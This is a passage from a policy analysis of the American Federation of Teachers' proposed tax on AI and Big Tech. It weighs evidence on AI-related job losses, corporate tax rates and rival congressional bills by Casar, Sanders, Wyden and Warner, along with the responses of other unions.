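Peng scored occupations on how much of the work AI can do and how far the work still needs a person. By these scores, insurance claims clerks and bill collectors are easy to replace, while AI would make construction managers more productive. Using a statistical regression, Peng then estimated that over the previous year AI had eliminated about 25,000 jobs a month by replacing workers and added about 9,000 by raising productivity, a net loss of 16,000 a month.

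Goldman Sachs' *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost* (2026) describes this estimate as a reduction in monthly payroll growth, and also estimates a rise of 0.1 percentage point in the unemployment rate. If employers would have added 100,000 jobs in a month but added 84,000 instead, the loss is 16,000 even if they dismissed nobody. The "workers" who Weingarten says "lose their jobs" therefore include people who were never hired. Peng thought the true effect was probably smaller, because the method did not fully capture hiring for data-center construction or the extra demand that comes with higher productivity.

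Five days after the speech, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Gen Z is losing the most in the AI economy* that Goldman's estimate had fallen from 16,000 jobs a month to about 11,000. The US economy destroys about 29 million jobs a year and creates about 30 million, according to the Miami Herald. Even at 16,000 a month, AI would account for 192,000 of the jobs destroyed each year, or 0.7 percent.

### Employment evidence from late 2026

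Goldman also counts layoffs that companies blame on AI. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in December, in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, that the count reached 208,000 for the period from May 2023 through October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. The count omits jobs that employers left unfilled, and it may include some cuts that companies would have made anyway and found it convenient to blame on AI. The monthly figures also vary widely. A separate count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas shows a record 38,579 announced cuts attributed to AI in May, the month of Weingarten's speech, and only 1,265 in October.

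In the same note, Goldman estimates that construction jobs connected with data centers have grown by 319,000 more than the general trend since 2022. An opponent of the tax could say that AI has so far created more work than it has destroyed. But the two figures measure different things, and the construction jobs end when the data centers are finished. More importantly, Premise 1 requires only that some people bear costs, and an electrician's new job does not compensate a graphic designer for losing one.

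Layoffs overall have stayed low. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that employers laid off 1.6 million people in September, or 1 percent of payrolls, and that new unemployment claims were at a record low in early November. The better evidence of harm is in hiring, which has been weak.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll records covering millions of US workers and found no widespread displacement across the economy. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 19 percent below where it would have been had it kept pace with less exposed occupations (Quasa, *AI’s 19% Entry-Level Employment Gap, Explained*, 2026). The gap, up from about 15 percent a year earlier, came mainly from reduced hiring. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

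The study does not prove that AI is the cause. A Chinese summary, *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作* (冷眸, 2026), lists the researchers' reservations: the gap shrinks when they account for education, part of it began before generative AI was widely used, and some national surveys show a smaller gap.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for the effect in one such survey and did not find it. Relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees, recent graduates did not have significantly higher unemployment in the summer of 2026 than in earlier summers. The result held when they included people who wanted a job but had stopped looking. Both studies can be right, because a graduate who fails to get a programming job and takes one in a shop is missing from the payroll records for programmers but counted as employed in the survey. The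 harm in that case is a worse job, which the unemployment rate does not measure.

Most of the damage Weingarten described has not happened yet. In August Goldman called AI's effects "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers", but in an October memo it described them as spreading to finance, telecommunications and administrative services, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*. The bank expects the low rate of layoffs to last about another year. One of its economists, Joseph Briggs, estimates that AI could eventually displace up to 9 percent of workers, with the losses concentrated in recessions. He also calculates that a 5 percent increase in the pace of job creation would absorb the displaced workers.

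A legislator could reasonably refuse to tax companies now for job losses that may never happen. One reply is that a fund takes years to build, and a recession is a bad time to start collecting for one. A law could address both points by enacting the tax now but collecting it only if displacement passed a stated level, but the AFT has not suggested this.

Weingarten gave no figures for household and environmental costs, which vary a great deal from place to place. Whether a data center raises a retiree's electricity bill depends partly on how state regulators divide the cost of new power plants and lines among customers. So premise 1 holds in a weaker form than the speech gave it. AI has probably made it harder for some young people to start a career, and data centers impose costs on some communities.

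### Whether those who profit should pay

Pollution is the standard example of a harm that the person responsible should pay for. If a data center's generators pollute the air, the owner has no reason to consider the harm to neighbors, so the generators run more than they should. A tax on the emissions gives the owner a reason to run them less.

A lost job is harder to fit into this pattern. Suppose an employer replaces a clerk who costs $60,000 a year with software that does the work for $20,000. The clerk loses $60,000 in wages, but the employer or its customers gain $40,000. If the clerk finds another job that pays more than $20,000, the country as a whole is richer. Progress has always involved losses like this, and the companies that sold spreadsheets did not have to compensate bookkeepers.

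Weingarten has a good answer, which is that the country's gain does not help the clerk. If the winners gain more than the losers lose, they could compensate the losers in full and still be better off, but they have no reason to do so unless a law requires it. This argument from fairness does not need any comparison with pollution.

The fairness argument leaves open which winners should pay. The employer decided to replace the clerk and keeps part of the saving, and its customers may get lower prices. The AI developer gets only the $20,000 and has to cover its own costs from that. Taxing the developer is simpler than finding every employer that has automated a job, and the developer would pass some of the tax on to those employers through higher prices. But those are reasons of convenience, and on fairness alone, a tax on everyone who gained from AI would be at least as good.

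Ability to pay is the better reason for choosing Big Tech. Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta could plainly afford a few percent of their earnings. OpenAI and Anthropic reported large losses, so their ability to pay is doubtful, at least until they become profitable.

### The public's contribution to the technology

The delegates' premise about public research and publicly educated workers avoids most of these difficulties, since nobody has to prove that AI caused a particular layoff. But it applies to almost every company. A drug maker uses publicly funded research, and a trucking firm uses public roads and hires drivers who learned to read in public schools. If this creates a debt, all profitable companies owe it, and the natural way to collect it is the ordinary corporate income tax.

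In *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, the law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz make a version of this argument that is more specific to AI. Developers trained their models on the public's writing and other data, often without consent, and the professors argue that the models would be worthless without that data. A trucking firm does not owe the public for anything equivalent. The resolution comes close to this argument when it mentions workers and educators whose "labor, knowledge and public institutions" help generate the profits.

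Their argument, however, supports a different remedy from the union's. Bearer-Friend and Polcz want AI companies to pay in newly issued shares, which would make the public a part owner with a vote and would work even for a company with no profit. A claim based on training data also applies to the companies that trained models on it, so it would justify charging Anthropic and OpenAI before Apple, whereas a tax on earnings would charge Apple first.

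### What the largest companies pay now

The federal tax rate on corporate profit is 21 percent. The most striking example of a company falling below it is Microsoft, at 2.4 percent by Ramzanali's figure. Alphabet is a less extreme case. According to its accounts, its worldwide income tax, excluding tax deferred to later years, fell from about 21 percent of pretax profit in 2024 to under 12 percent in 2025.

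Much of the change comes from the 2025 tax law, which lets companies deduct the full cost of equipment and domestic research at once. Previously, they had to spread the research deduction over five years. The law also let them quickly claim research deductions left over from 2022 through 2024, so part of the 2025 drop is temporary.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, objects in *The AI Tax Movement Is Built on a Myth* that low rates like these mostly reflect when companies take their deductions. The objection has merit. If a company buys $100 of servers and deducts all of it at once, instead of $20 a year for five years, its tax bill falls by $16.80 in the first year. It pays that money back over the next four years because its deductions are smaller. With interest at 5 percent, the delay is worth only about $1.90.

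But a company that keeps buying more servers, as Alphabet plans to, can renew the delay every year. If it borrows to buy them, it can also deduct the interest. Brookings' *The tax code already has an AI policy* (2026) describes this as a subsidy for debt-financed data centers. An immediate deduction already cancels the tax on an investment that only just pays for itself, so also deducting interest pushes the effective rate below zero.

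Cato also denies that the tax code favors capital over labor. It puts the top federal rate on each at about 40 percent, counting both the corporate tax and taxes on dividends and capital gains, and the average rate on each at close to half that. The MIT Stone Center's *How the US tax code incentivizes companies to replace workers with AI* (2026) gives very different figures of 25.5 percent on labor and 5 percent on software and equipment, taken from a 2020 study by Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo.

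The disagreement is mostly about what to measure. Cato's figures cover all income from capital, including profit from a strong market position. The MIT figures cover the tax on buying one more piece of software or equipment, which is closer to the choice an employer faces between a machine and a worker. The second layer of tax that Cato counts also doesn't apply when a pension fund or retirement account owns the shares. The MIT comparison is more useful for deciding whether the tax code encourages automation, though its estimates predate the 2025 law.

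Existing taxes would still collect a good deal from an AI boom. TaxProf Blog's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (2026) excerpts a projection by Iselin and Nunn in which rapid AI growth adds as much as $216 billion, or 3.3 percent, to federal revenue by 2030. The gain would be about twice as large if workers kept their present share of national income. Taxes on labor provide two-thirds of federal revenue, according to Wenger's *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?* (2026), so a shift of income from wages to profits costs the government revenue even when the economy grows.

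Premise 4 is weaker at the local level. The Tax Foundation's *Should We Tax Artificial Intelligence?* page describes data centers as heavily taxed and important to local budgets. Since local schools rely mainly on property tax, a district with a large data center may already be getting money from Big Tech, unless the county waived the tax to attract the data center.

### Whether AI should have its own tax

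*Future tax policy*, a Brookings article by Korinek and Lockwood, distinguishes AI that people consume from AI that businesses use to produce something else. A household's chatbot subscription is consumption, while a hospital's billing system is an input. Taxing the billing system raises the cost of health care, much as a tax on steel raises the cost of cars and bridges. Korinek and Lockwood therefore prefer taxes on consumption to taxes on computing power, though they leave room for taxing the resources that far more capable AI systems might one day accumulate for themselves. The article discloses that Korinek has an unpaid seat on Anthropic's economic advisory council.

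Michel adds in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas* that workers earn more when they have better tools, so a tax that slows investment in AI would eventually hold down wages. Michel also thinks the tax base is too small and too easy to move for the tax to raise significant money. Douglas Holtz-Eakin told Bloomberg Government that taxes on income and consumption can handle AI like any other new source of income or consumption. He did not expect AI to displace workers faster than the country could cope.

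The opposing argument starts from the fact that workers are taxed more heavily than machines. Suppose a worker costs an employer $80,000 a year, including $20,000 in tax, and a machine that does the same job costs $70,000, including $3,000 in tax. The employer saves $10,000 by choosing the machine. Without the taxes, the worker would cost $60,000 and the machine $67,000, so the employer would keep the worker. Automation in this case makes the country slightly poorer, and a higher tax on the machine would prevent it. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that the tax code has led companies to automate in cases like this, where machines have little or no real advantage. Simon Johnson, a Nobel laureate in economics, has called a compute tax "a sensible policy lever to consider" for slowing automation, according to the Cato Institute (2026), which rejects the idea.

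If AI mostly makes workers more productive, Michel is right and a special tax would hurt them, but if it mostly replaces them for small savings, the tax would help. Peng's estimates suggest that AI does both, with replacement the larger effect for now. But the bias in the tax code affects all equipment, so it is a reason to tax labor and capital more equally, not to tax AI more heavily than other equipment.

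These objections are strongest against a tax on hardware or data processing, which would make each additional use of AI more expensive. They are weaker against a tax on Big Tech's earnings, because part of those earnings comes from market power and would continue despite the tax. An earnings tax is also easier to define, as long as the law does not require separating AI profits from other profits. But it would do little to discourage automation, because an employer would pay no extra tax for replacing a worker.

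Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, complain that lawmakers have jumped to "which tax?" without settling what the tax is for. The complaint also applies to the AFT, because its premises about harm support taxing whatever does the harm, while its premises about wealth and the public's contribution support taxing profit, and no single tax base serves both purposes well.

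### Tax breaks, the corporate rate and specific harms

Congress could instead close some existing tax breaks. The five large technology companies in Ramzanali's paper received $75 billion in tax breaks in 2025. Ending a sixth of that would raise about as much in the first year as a 3 percent tax on the earnings of Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta. Revenue would then fall, because the deductions the companies could no longer take immediately would reduce their taxes in later years. Farmers and manufacturers also deduct the cost of equipment immediately, so Congress would have to end that deduction for them too or write a special rule for data centers, which are at least easier to identify than AI profits.

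Raising the general corporate rate would not require a definition of AI or Big Tech. Observatorio Global UDLAP's *AI tax debate misses*, a summary of Gordon and Patel's article, lists it with higher capital gains taxes, a wealth tax and a broad consumption tax as ways to avoid singling out AI. On its own, though, it would do little to raise taxes on the companies Weingarten has in mind. If Microsoft's effective rate is 2.4 percent when the official rate is 21 percent, an official rate of 28 percent would raise it to only about 3.2 percent, assuming its tax breaks work by reducing taxable income and do not change. The effective rate of a retailer with few deductions would rise by nearly the full seven percentage points. Closing tax breaks first would make a higher rate more effective.

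Taxes on specific harms would suit the environmental part of the argument best. Ramzanali's list includes charges on data centers' electricity, emissions and water. A company could lower its water fee by cooling its servers with recycled water, but a tax on its earnings would be the same however much drinking water it used. A ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage whether it comes from a data center or a cement plant, so a consistent policy would tax emissions from both.

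Job losses are too hard to measure for this approach to work well, so it may be better to help workers directly and raise the money elsewhere. *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* (Litan 2026) proposes insurance for workers displaced by AI. *When Taxing AI, Don't Reinvent the Wheel* (Muresianu) opposes special AI taxes but proposes reforming unemployment insurance and the tax treatment of worker training. A tech tax could pay for either remedy, but so could other revenue.

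Narrower tax breaks, environmental charges and insurance for displaced workers would together probably fit Weingarten's premises best. This combination would be harder to campaign on than a tech tax. Congress might also find it harder to pass, since each part has its own opponents, and that is perhaps the best practical argument for a single tax on a few unpopular companies.

### From harmed workers to school budgets

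If all of Weingarten's premises are true, technology companies should pay for the harm that AI does to workers. To show that schools should get the money, the argument needs a further premise, such as that spending on schools would repair the harm or prevent more of it.

School funding is a poor way to repair the harm to people who lose work to AI. A bill collector who loses a job at 45 gains nothing from smaller classes in the local elementary school. Goldman Sachs puts education workers among those AI is most likely to help, so the harm is not concentrated among the AFT's members in schools either. The tax could pay the people who lost work instead, though any money spent on schools would leave less for them. Peng estimates that AI replaces 25,000 jobs a month, or 300,000 a year. An illustrative 3 percent tax on the earnings of Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta would raise $12.4 billion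 if avoidance shrank the tax base by a tenth, or about $41,000 for each of those jobs.

Prevention is more promising. ifeng's *斯坦福研究：22~25岁职场新人受AI冲击最大* (2026) reports that the Stanford payroll study found higher education cushions the effect of AI on employment. This applies to public schools only indirectly, because they prepare pupils for college. Weingarten made the connection in her May speech, arguing that AI makes critical thinking and the ability to apply knowledge more valuable and that more money improves what pupils learn. But a child who starts kindergarten in 2027 will finish high school in 2040, and nobody knows which skills employers will want by then. Career courses for teenagers would give quicker results.

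AI could also harm school budgets directly. State governments provide almost half of public schools' revenue, much of it from taxes on income and sales. If many workers in a state lost their jobs, those taxes would bring in less and schools could face cuts. Money from a tech tax would then replace the lost revenue. The late-2026 employment figures show no sign of job losses on that scale.

The delegates' premise about publicly educated workers gives schools a more direct claim to the revenue, since it does not depend on any harm. But that claim is about what schools deserve, and a legislature also has to consider where the next dollar would do the most good. Schools would then have to compete with retraining, health care and the other uses in the union's resolution.

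## How lawmakers and other unions responded

Members of Congress have proposed several taxes on AI since May 2026, but they seem to have worked separately from the AFT. The union is known to have endorsed only one of these proposals, a House bill by Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat. None of them guarantees money to public schools. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, which improves the chances of a vote on an AI tax, but President Trump could still veto it.

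### Direct responses to the AFT

Few if any lawmakers have publicly responded to the AFT's own proposal, perhaps partly because it is vague and gives them little to support or oppose.

The timing of the first congressional proposals suggests that they were not a response to the union's. According to the progressive news site Common Dreams, Sen. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, called for a tax on AI in a Time column on the Wednesday that Weingarten gave the speech. Casar published a similar column the next day and did not mention the union.

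The clearest link came on August 7, when Weingarten joined Rep. Greg Casar and two other House Democrats on a press call to announce the lawmakers' bill. The AFT supported their tax, but the lawmakers were not adopting the union's proposal. In Casar's press release, the sponsors cited job losses and inequality to justify the tax, much as Weingarten had in May, but did not mention the ten-point plan or the July resolution.

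### Warren's and Casar's columns

Roll Call reported that Warren proposed an excise tax on the energy that data centers use, a wealth tax, and a corporate minimum tax. She wanted the money for health care, a jobs guarantee, unemployment insurance, and "free education and apprenticeships". Public schools are already free, so she probably meant college and job training.

In *Tax AI to Create Jobs*, Casar (2026) proposed taxing AI companies based on both the number of tokens and the computing power used to train and run their models, with a higher rate for AI used by big corporations. The revenue would pay for a jobs program modeled on the Works Progress Administration, which employed millions of Americans during the Great Depression. Casar named teaching children as one kind of work that needs more people.

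Casar preferred a tax on use to one on profit because employers might dismiss workers before the AI companies make a profit. A tax on use would start immediately and grow as AI spread, unlike the tax on earnings that Weingarten prioritized in May.

Casar answered the objection that a tax would slow the adoption of AI by saying this was "a feature as much as a bug", because a delay would give workers time to adapt. This is in slight tension with the plan to fund jobs from the same tax, which would raise less money the more it discouraged automation. But the jobs program would also need less money if fewer people lost their jobs.

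### Sanders's tax in company stock

Sen. Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, proposed a much larger tax in June. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would require each AI company with more than $200 million a year in AI receipts to issue enough new stock to give the federal government 50 percent of its shares. A company with 100 million shares, for example, would issue another 100 million to the government. Existing shareholders would keep their shares but own only half the company.

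The bill adds a further tax whenever a company issues more stock, including stock it gives to employees, so the press's general description of it as a one-time tax is not quite right. If the same company later issued 1 million shares to its staff, it would owe the government another 1 million shares to keep the public's stake at half.

The stock would go into a public fund run by seven commissioners, who would vote the shares and choose representatives for the companies' boards. Each year Congress could spend 5 percent of the fund's average market value on direct payments to Americans and on needs such as health care, education and housing. The bill's findings cite a Texas state fund that distributed nearly $5 billion to schools for the 2026–27 school year, so Sanders clearly had schools in mind as one possible use. But the bill does not reserve any of the money for them.

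Sanders estimated that the first annual payments would be about $1,000 per person, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*. With about 340 million people in the country, that would cost $340 billion a year. If the fund distributed 5 percent of its value each year, it would need to hold $6.8 trillion in stock, so the AI businesses would have to be worth about $13.6 trillion combined. The payments would also leave none of the distribution for schools.

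The source of the cash is also unclear. Sanders told reporters that it would come from dividends, since the fund would not sell its shares, but he acknowledged that many AI companies are not profitable. Large technology companies that do pay dividends usually pay 1 percent of their market value or less. At 1 percent, a $6.8 trillion fund would receive $68 billion a year, or $200 per person. The commissioners could use the public's votes to press for higher dividends, though the companies would then have less to invest.

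FastDemocracy's *S 4825* (2026) lists the bill's last action as its June 18 referral to the Senate Finance Committee. The AFT would find it harder to support this bill than a small tax on revenue, because the bill would cost teachers' pension funds money. A fund with $1 billion of stock in a company that worked only on AI would lose about half of that value, other things being equal.

### The House bill that the AFT endorsed

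Casar introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act in the U.S. House of Representatives on August 6, 2026, with two fellow Democrats, Reps. Valerie Foushee of North Carolina and Sara Jacobs of California. The bill went to the Education and Workforce Committee and to the Ways and Means Committee, which handles taxes. Rep. Ro Khanna, also a California Democrat, became a cosponsor two weeks later.

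The bill replaces the token count in Casar's column with dollar values. A company would pay 2 percent of the value of its tokens or 3 percent of its revenue from AI services and certain transactions with affiliates, whichever is larger. A company with $10 billion of AI revenue would owe at least $300 million. It would owe more only if its tokens were worth over $15 billion, which could happen if it processed many tokens for people who use its chatbot for free.

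Those rates apply while unemployment is 5 percent or less, and they rise as unemployment goes above that level. PolicyRisk's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a bill tracker's summary, explains that the bill uses a broader unemployment rate known as U-4, which also counts people who have stopped looking for work because they believe there is none for them. The tax would bring in more money when more people needed jobs. But unemployment also rises in recessions that have nothing to do with AI, and AI companies would face a higher tax just as their customers were cutting back.

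Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University who supports the bill, argued that the tax would raise little if the predictions of mass job losses proved wrong. But companies would owe the tax on AI that helps people work as well as on AI that replaces them. At its third-quarter pace in 2026, Anthropic alone would owe about $2 billion a year, even if unemployment were low.

All the revenue would go into a trust fund for a new Work Protection Administration in the Department of Labor. The agency would award competitive grants to states, cities, tribes, nonprofits, unions, and schools and colleges. Recipients would have to use the money to hire adults for at least 30 hours a week, with health coverage and at least 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave. Education is one of 17 eligible areas, so a school district could apply for money to hire tutors or classroom aides, but funding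 would not be guaranteed.

The amount for schools could be quite small. For example, a 3 percent tax on $200 billion of AI revenue would raise $6 billion. The bill lets the government spend up to 20 percent of the fund on existing job training programs, which would leave $4.8 billion if it spent the full 20 percent. If the 17 areas received equal shares, education would get about $282 million. At $80,000 per job, including benefits, that would pay for about 3,500 jobs, or roughly one for every four school districts.

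The bill probably appeals to the AFT for reasons beyond school funding. It would tax AI companies to help displaced workers, the purpose Weingarten described in May, and create public jobs that unions could organize. But it covers only part of the July resolution, since it would tax only AI and would not guarantee money for pensions or school budgets.

### Two Senate plans for data centers

Sen. Ron Wyden of Oregon, the senior Democrat on the Finance Committee, proposed an excise tax on data centers on August 6, the same day Casar introduced the House bill. Becker (2026), in *Wyden proposes new taxes on data centers*, reported that the rate would be "low single-digit" and called the plan less aggressive than the nationwide moratorium on new data centers that Sanders and Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had proposed.

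Wyden released draft bill text on October 23. Data center operators would pay the tax. Data centers would also lose several tax breaks, including the immediate deduction for equipment, research credits and the benefits for investing in "opportunity zones", which are mostly poor areas. Wyden argued that the building boom shows technology companies do not need them.

Ending tax breaks and imposing a new tax would affect companies differently. An unprofitable operator gets little immediate benefit from a deduction, so it would lose little at first if Congress ended it, but it would owe the excise tax from the start. A very profitable company such as Microsoft would pay more under both measures.

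The revenue would help pay for assistance to workers. According to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026), a companion bill would set minimum standards for unemployment benefits, extend the benefits in downturns and create an allowance for job seekers the current system excludes, such as gig workers. People displaced by AI could also receive "transition wages" while they retrained. Warren, Sen. Michael Bennet and the Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, cosponsored the companion bill, which does not necessarily mean they support the tax.

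Wyden did not offer public schools any of the money in his announcement. The AFT was not among the three organizations it listed as endorsing the companion bill.

Sen. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, took a milder approach. His bill, the U.S. Senate's *National Workforce Transition Fund Act of 2026* (2026), is dated July 21 and would finance a worker-training fund through data centers "rather than taxing artificial intelligence usage or innovation directly". The Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026) says the money would come from limiting certain data-center tax breaks. The tax changes would be temporary and the funding plan would last five years, according to PolicyRisk's *National Workforce Transition Fund Act of 2026* (2026).

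Warner's bill sets out how to decide who has been harmed by AI, a question Weingarten left open in May. The Labor Department would identify priority groups from unemployment claims, wage records and trends in entry-level hiring, and workers would not have to prove that they lost their jobs to AI. A recent graduate who had never been hired could therefore qualify, which fits the evidence that AI has so far affected hiring more than layoffs. The drawback is that some money would go to people whose troubles had another cause.

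The bill would support training accounts, tuition assistance and grants to employers that retain or redeploy workers. Colleges could gain students, and their representatives could sit on the advisory board, but none of this would add to a school district's ordinary budget.

| Proposal | Tax and rate | Who pays | Use of the money | Possible benefit to schools | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders | 50% of the company's stock, with more due when it issues new shares | Companies with over $200 million in AI receipts | Payments to the public; health care, education, housing and other needs | Possible, with no fixed share | Went to the Senate Finance Committee in June |
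| Casar, Foushee and Jacobs | The larger of 2% of token value or 3% of AI revenue, rising with unemployment | Large AI companies; some employers that run open-weight models | Public jobs and training | Competitive grants for hiring | Went to two House committees in August |
| Wyden | Low single-digit excise tax, plus an end to some tax breaks | Data center operators and owners | Help for displaced workers | None announced | Draft text came out in October |
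| Warner | Temporary limits on tax breaks; no tax on AI use | Companies that claim the breaks for AI data centers | Worker training and transition | Indirect, mainly through colleges | Warner introduced it in July |

The AFT could reasonably support all four, since each would make technology companies pay for some of the effects of AI. But the sponsors mostly want to spend the money on workers, and schools would have to compete for a share or get none.

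### Republicans and the Trump administration

Not all Republican senators reject the idea. Sen. Mike Rounds expects a tax to drive AI development abroad, and he does not want to leave the important decisions about it to China. Casar responds that a race to the bottom would not benefit workers in either country. Rounds's concern is more serious for a large tax than a small one, since a 3 percent tax would be a minor cost for a company growing as fast as Anthropic.

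Sen. Josh Hawley of Missouri, a frequent critic of AI companies, told Roll Call that the push to tax them was "not bad." He also wanted working people to have a say in how employers adopt AI and where companies build data centers. His comments showed sympathy for the general idea but did not commit him to voting for any of these bills.

Other Republicans have joined Democrats on measures that don't include a tax. Osmonbekov describes a bill by two senators from each party that would improve the tracking of layoffs caused by AI and study a rapid retraining program. In the House, Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, and Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, proposed a tax credit for companies that train their employees to use AI. It would cover 30 percent of the cost, up to $2,500 per employee each year. The credit is meant to help workers adjust, but unlike a tech tax, it would reduce government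 revenue.

Trump has shown interest in a different way to share the gains, through federal ownership stakes in AI companies. In June he told reporters about plans to meet the companies to discuss such stakes, and said that "pieces could be given to the American public". Sanders's plan also involves public ownership, but it would require the companies to hand over half of their stock and would give the public a large say in how they operate. Trump spoke of a partnership and did not say how large the stakes would be. Sanders had not discussed his bill with the White House.

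A negotiated stake would probably not satisfy the AFT's demand either. The government would receive shares instead of regular revenue, and the shares would provide no money to spend until a company paid dividends or the government sold some of them. If the administration bought the shares, the companies would contribute nothing.

### What changes in January 2027

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 elections, so they will control the committees and the schedule of votes. Wyden is in line to chair the Senate Finance Committee. Sanders's bill went to that committee in June, when Republicans controlled it and Roll Call considered the bill unlikely to become law.

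Bills not enacted by the end of the current Congress on January 3 will expire, so Sanders, Casar and Warner will have to reintroduce theirs. That takes little effort, and the AFT could use the opportunity to ask them to add a guaranteed share for public schools, or find a member willing to introduce the union's own version of the tech tax.

The Constitution requires tax bills to start in the House. Casar's bill could begin there, while Wyden would have to attach his data-center excise tax to a House bill. In the Senate, opponents can usually block a bill unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to end debate. Budget reconciliation lets measures that mainly change taxes or spending pass without that vote. Wyden's tax would qualify fairly easily. Sanders's rules on board seats and the breakup of technology companies probably would not, because their effect on the budget is incidental.

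Trump could still veto a tech tax. Congress could override the veto only with two-thirds of the members voting in each house, which means 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Democrats would need Republican votes to reach those numbers. Democrats could put the tax into a larger bill that Trump wanted to sign, but he could then insist on removing it.

Even if the president vetoed the tax, Congress could still do some of what the AFT might want. Committees can hold hearings and question company executives, and their chairs can ask Congress's tax analysts for a revenue estimate, which the tech tax still lacks. States can also enact their own taxes, though they face the legal limits that have caused Maryland considerable trouble.

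### Other unions

The AFT belongs to the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions. At the federation's convention in June, delegates easily passed an AI resolution telling elected leaders to choose between Big Tech's profits and working people. According to Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026), speakers attacked employers' monitoring software, discriminatory algorithms and the use of personal data to set prices. Addressing those complaints would mainly require workplace and consumer rules. It is less clear whether the federation also wants a tax.

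A tax on data centers could divide the federation's member unions. Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026) reports that the building trades unions are among the strongest supporters of data centers because of the construction jobs. The AFT's July resolution names data-center operations as a target of the tech tax, and an electricians' union could well see that as a threat to its members' work. The member unions would find it easier to agree on a tax on AI revenue or on the profits of large companies.

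The unions have been more united against a federal law that would override state AI rules. In June, Weingarten and Sara Nelson, who leads a flight attendants' union, rejected such a bill by Reps. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their joint statement, the AFT's *Union Leaders Urge Congress to Reject the Great American AI Act*, followed one by the AFL-CIO and called the bill a giveaway to the AI industry. Such a law could also affect the tech tax. If it broadly limited states' power over AI, companies might argue that the limits cover special state taxes on AI.

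The American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees (AFSCME), another large public-sector union, joined the AFT in endorsing Casar's bill. *Make Billionaires and Corporations Pay Their Fair Share* (2026), a resolution for AFSCME's August convention, blames regressive tax policies for depriving public services of money. Public employees have much the same interest as teachers, since both depend on tax revenue for their pay.

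Casar did not name the National Education Association (NEA), a larger teachers' union than the AFT, among the bill's supporters. He gave only examples, so the omission does not mean that the NEA opposes the bill.

### The AFT's campaigning since July

The AFT promoted the tax most visibly at its July convention and at the launch of Casar's bill three weeks later. The July resolution commits the union to "support establishing" a tech tax, but does not require anyone to draft one. The next day, the AFT (2026) went further on a different tax issue when delegates promised to help state affiliates draft model legislation on the tax gap and to advocate for a federal bill, the Working Americans' Tax Cut Act.

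On an election page about Big Tech published before the convention, the AFT asked for human control over important decisions, bargaining rights, privacy and safer social media, but did not include the tax. The page is only weak evidence about the autumn campaign, because the tax was not yet union policy.

The union's later messages on AI focused mainly on subjects other than the tax. On September 15 Weingarten asked Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to investigate the AI industry's rapid, debt-financed expansion, which the AFT considers a threat to its members' retirement security. That concern complicates the case for relying on a tech tax, because if AI companies' revenue and share prices collapsed, pension funds would lose money and the tax would raise less, possibly while states were also cutting school budgets.

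Five days later, in AFT's *AI safety must be the priority* (2026), Weingarten urged officials to treat safety as seriously as innovation. In her post-election column, AFT's *Americans voted for pathways to a better life* (2026), she presented the results as a rejection of privatization and cuts to public schools. The union now has more allies in Congress, but it has had to divide its attention among the tech tax, AI safety, privacy and the older fight over school funding.

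## How technology companies and the union's critics responded

Technology companies appear to have said nothing in public about the AFT's tech tax, but OpenAI and Anthropic have discussed taxing AI in general, and industry groups have fought several other taxes on technology. The union has signed a privacy agreement with Microsoft and faced criticism for taking the industry's money.

### Silence on the tech tax

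Weingarten said in May that Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed "in principle" to the union's standards. Andrew Crook, an AFT spokesperson, told Chalkbeat after the speech that this did not mean the two companies had agreed to the tax, which was part of the union's ten-point plan. The union had not asked them about the tax.

Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Amazon and their trade associations do not seem to have taken a position on the proposed tax since. Their silence does not indicate support or opposition. A company has little reason to comment on a tax without a rate or a bill, and the three that fund the academy may also want to avoid a public quarrel with the union. In September, Anthropic praised the union's work in a statement to Sparks, but the statement was about privacy standards.

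The week before the speech, Amazon founder Jeff Bezos said on CNBC that doubling his taxes was "not going to help that teacher in Queens", according to Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026). He wanted the lower-earning half of Americans to pay no federal income tax. Whether a tax on the rich helps a teacher depends on how the government spends the money, which Weingarten did not specify in May.

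### OpenAI's ideas

OpenAI published a paper on economic policy in April 2026, seven weeks before Weingarten's speech. In it, OpenAI suggested raising more revenue from capital, and a passage quoted by Fortune (2026) lists capital gains, corporate income and "sustained AI-driven returns" as things to tax. OpenAI also proposed exploring "taxes related to automated labor". These ideas overlap with two of the four targets in the July resolution, AI-driven profits and large-scale automation systems.

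OpenAI might owe very little under such taxes for some years. Investors pay capital gains tax, employers would probably pay a tax on automated labor, and OpenAI has no profit to tax. A tax on tokens or AI revenue would cost OpenAI money immediately, but the passage mentions neither.

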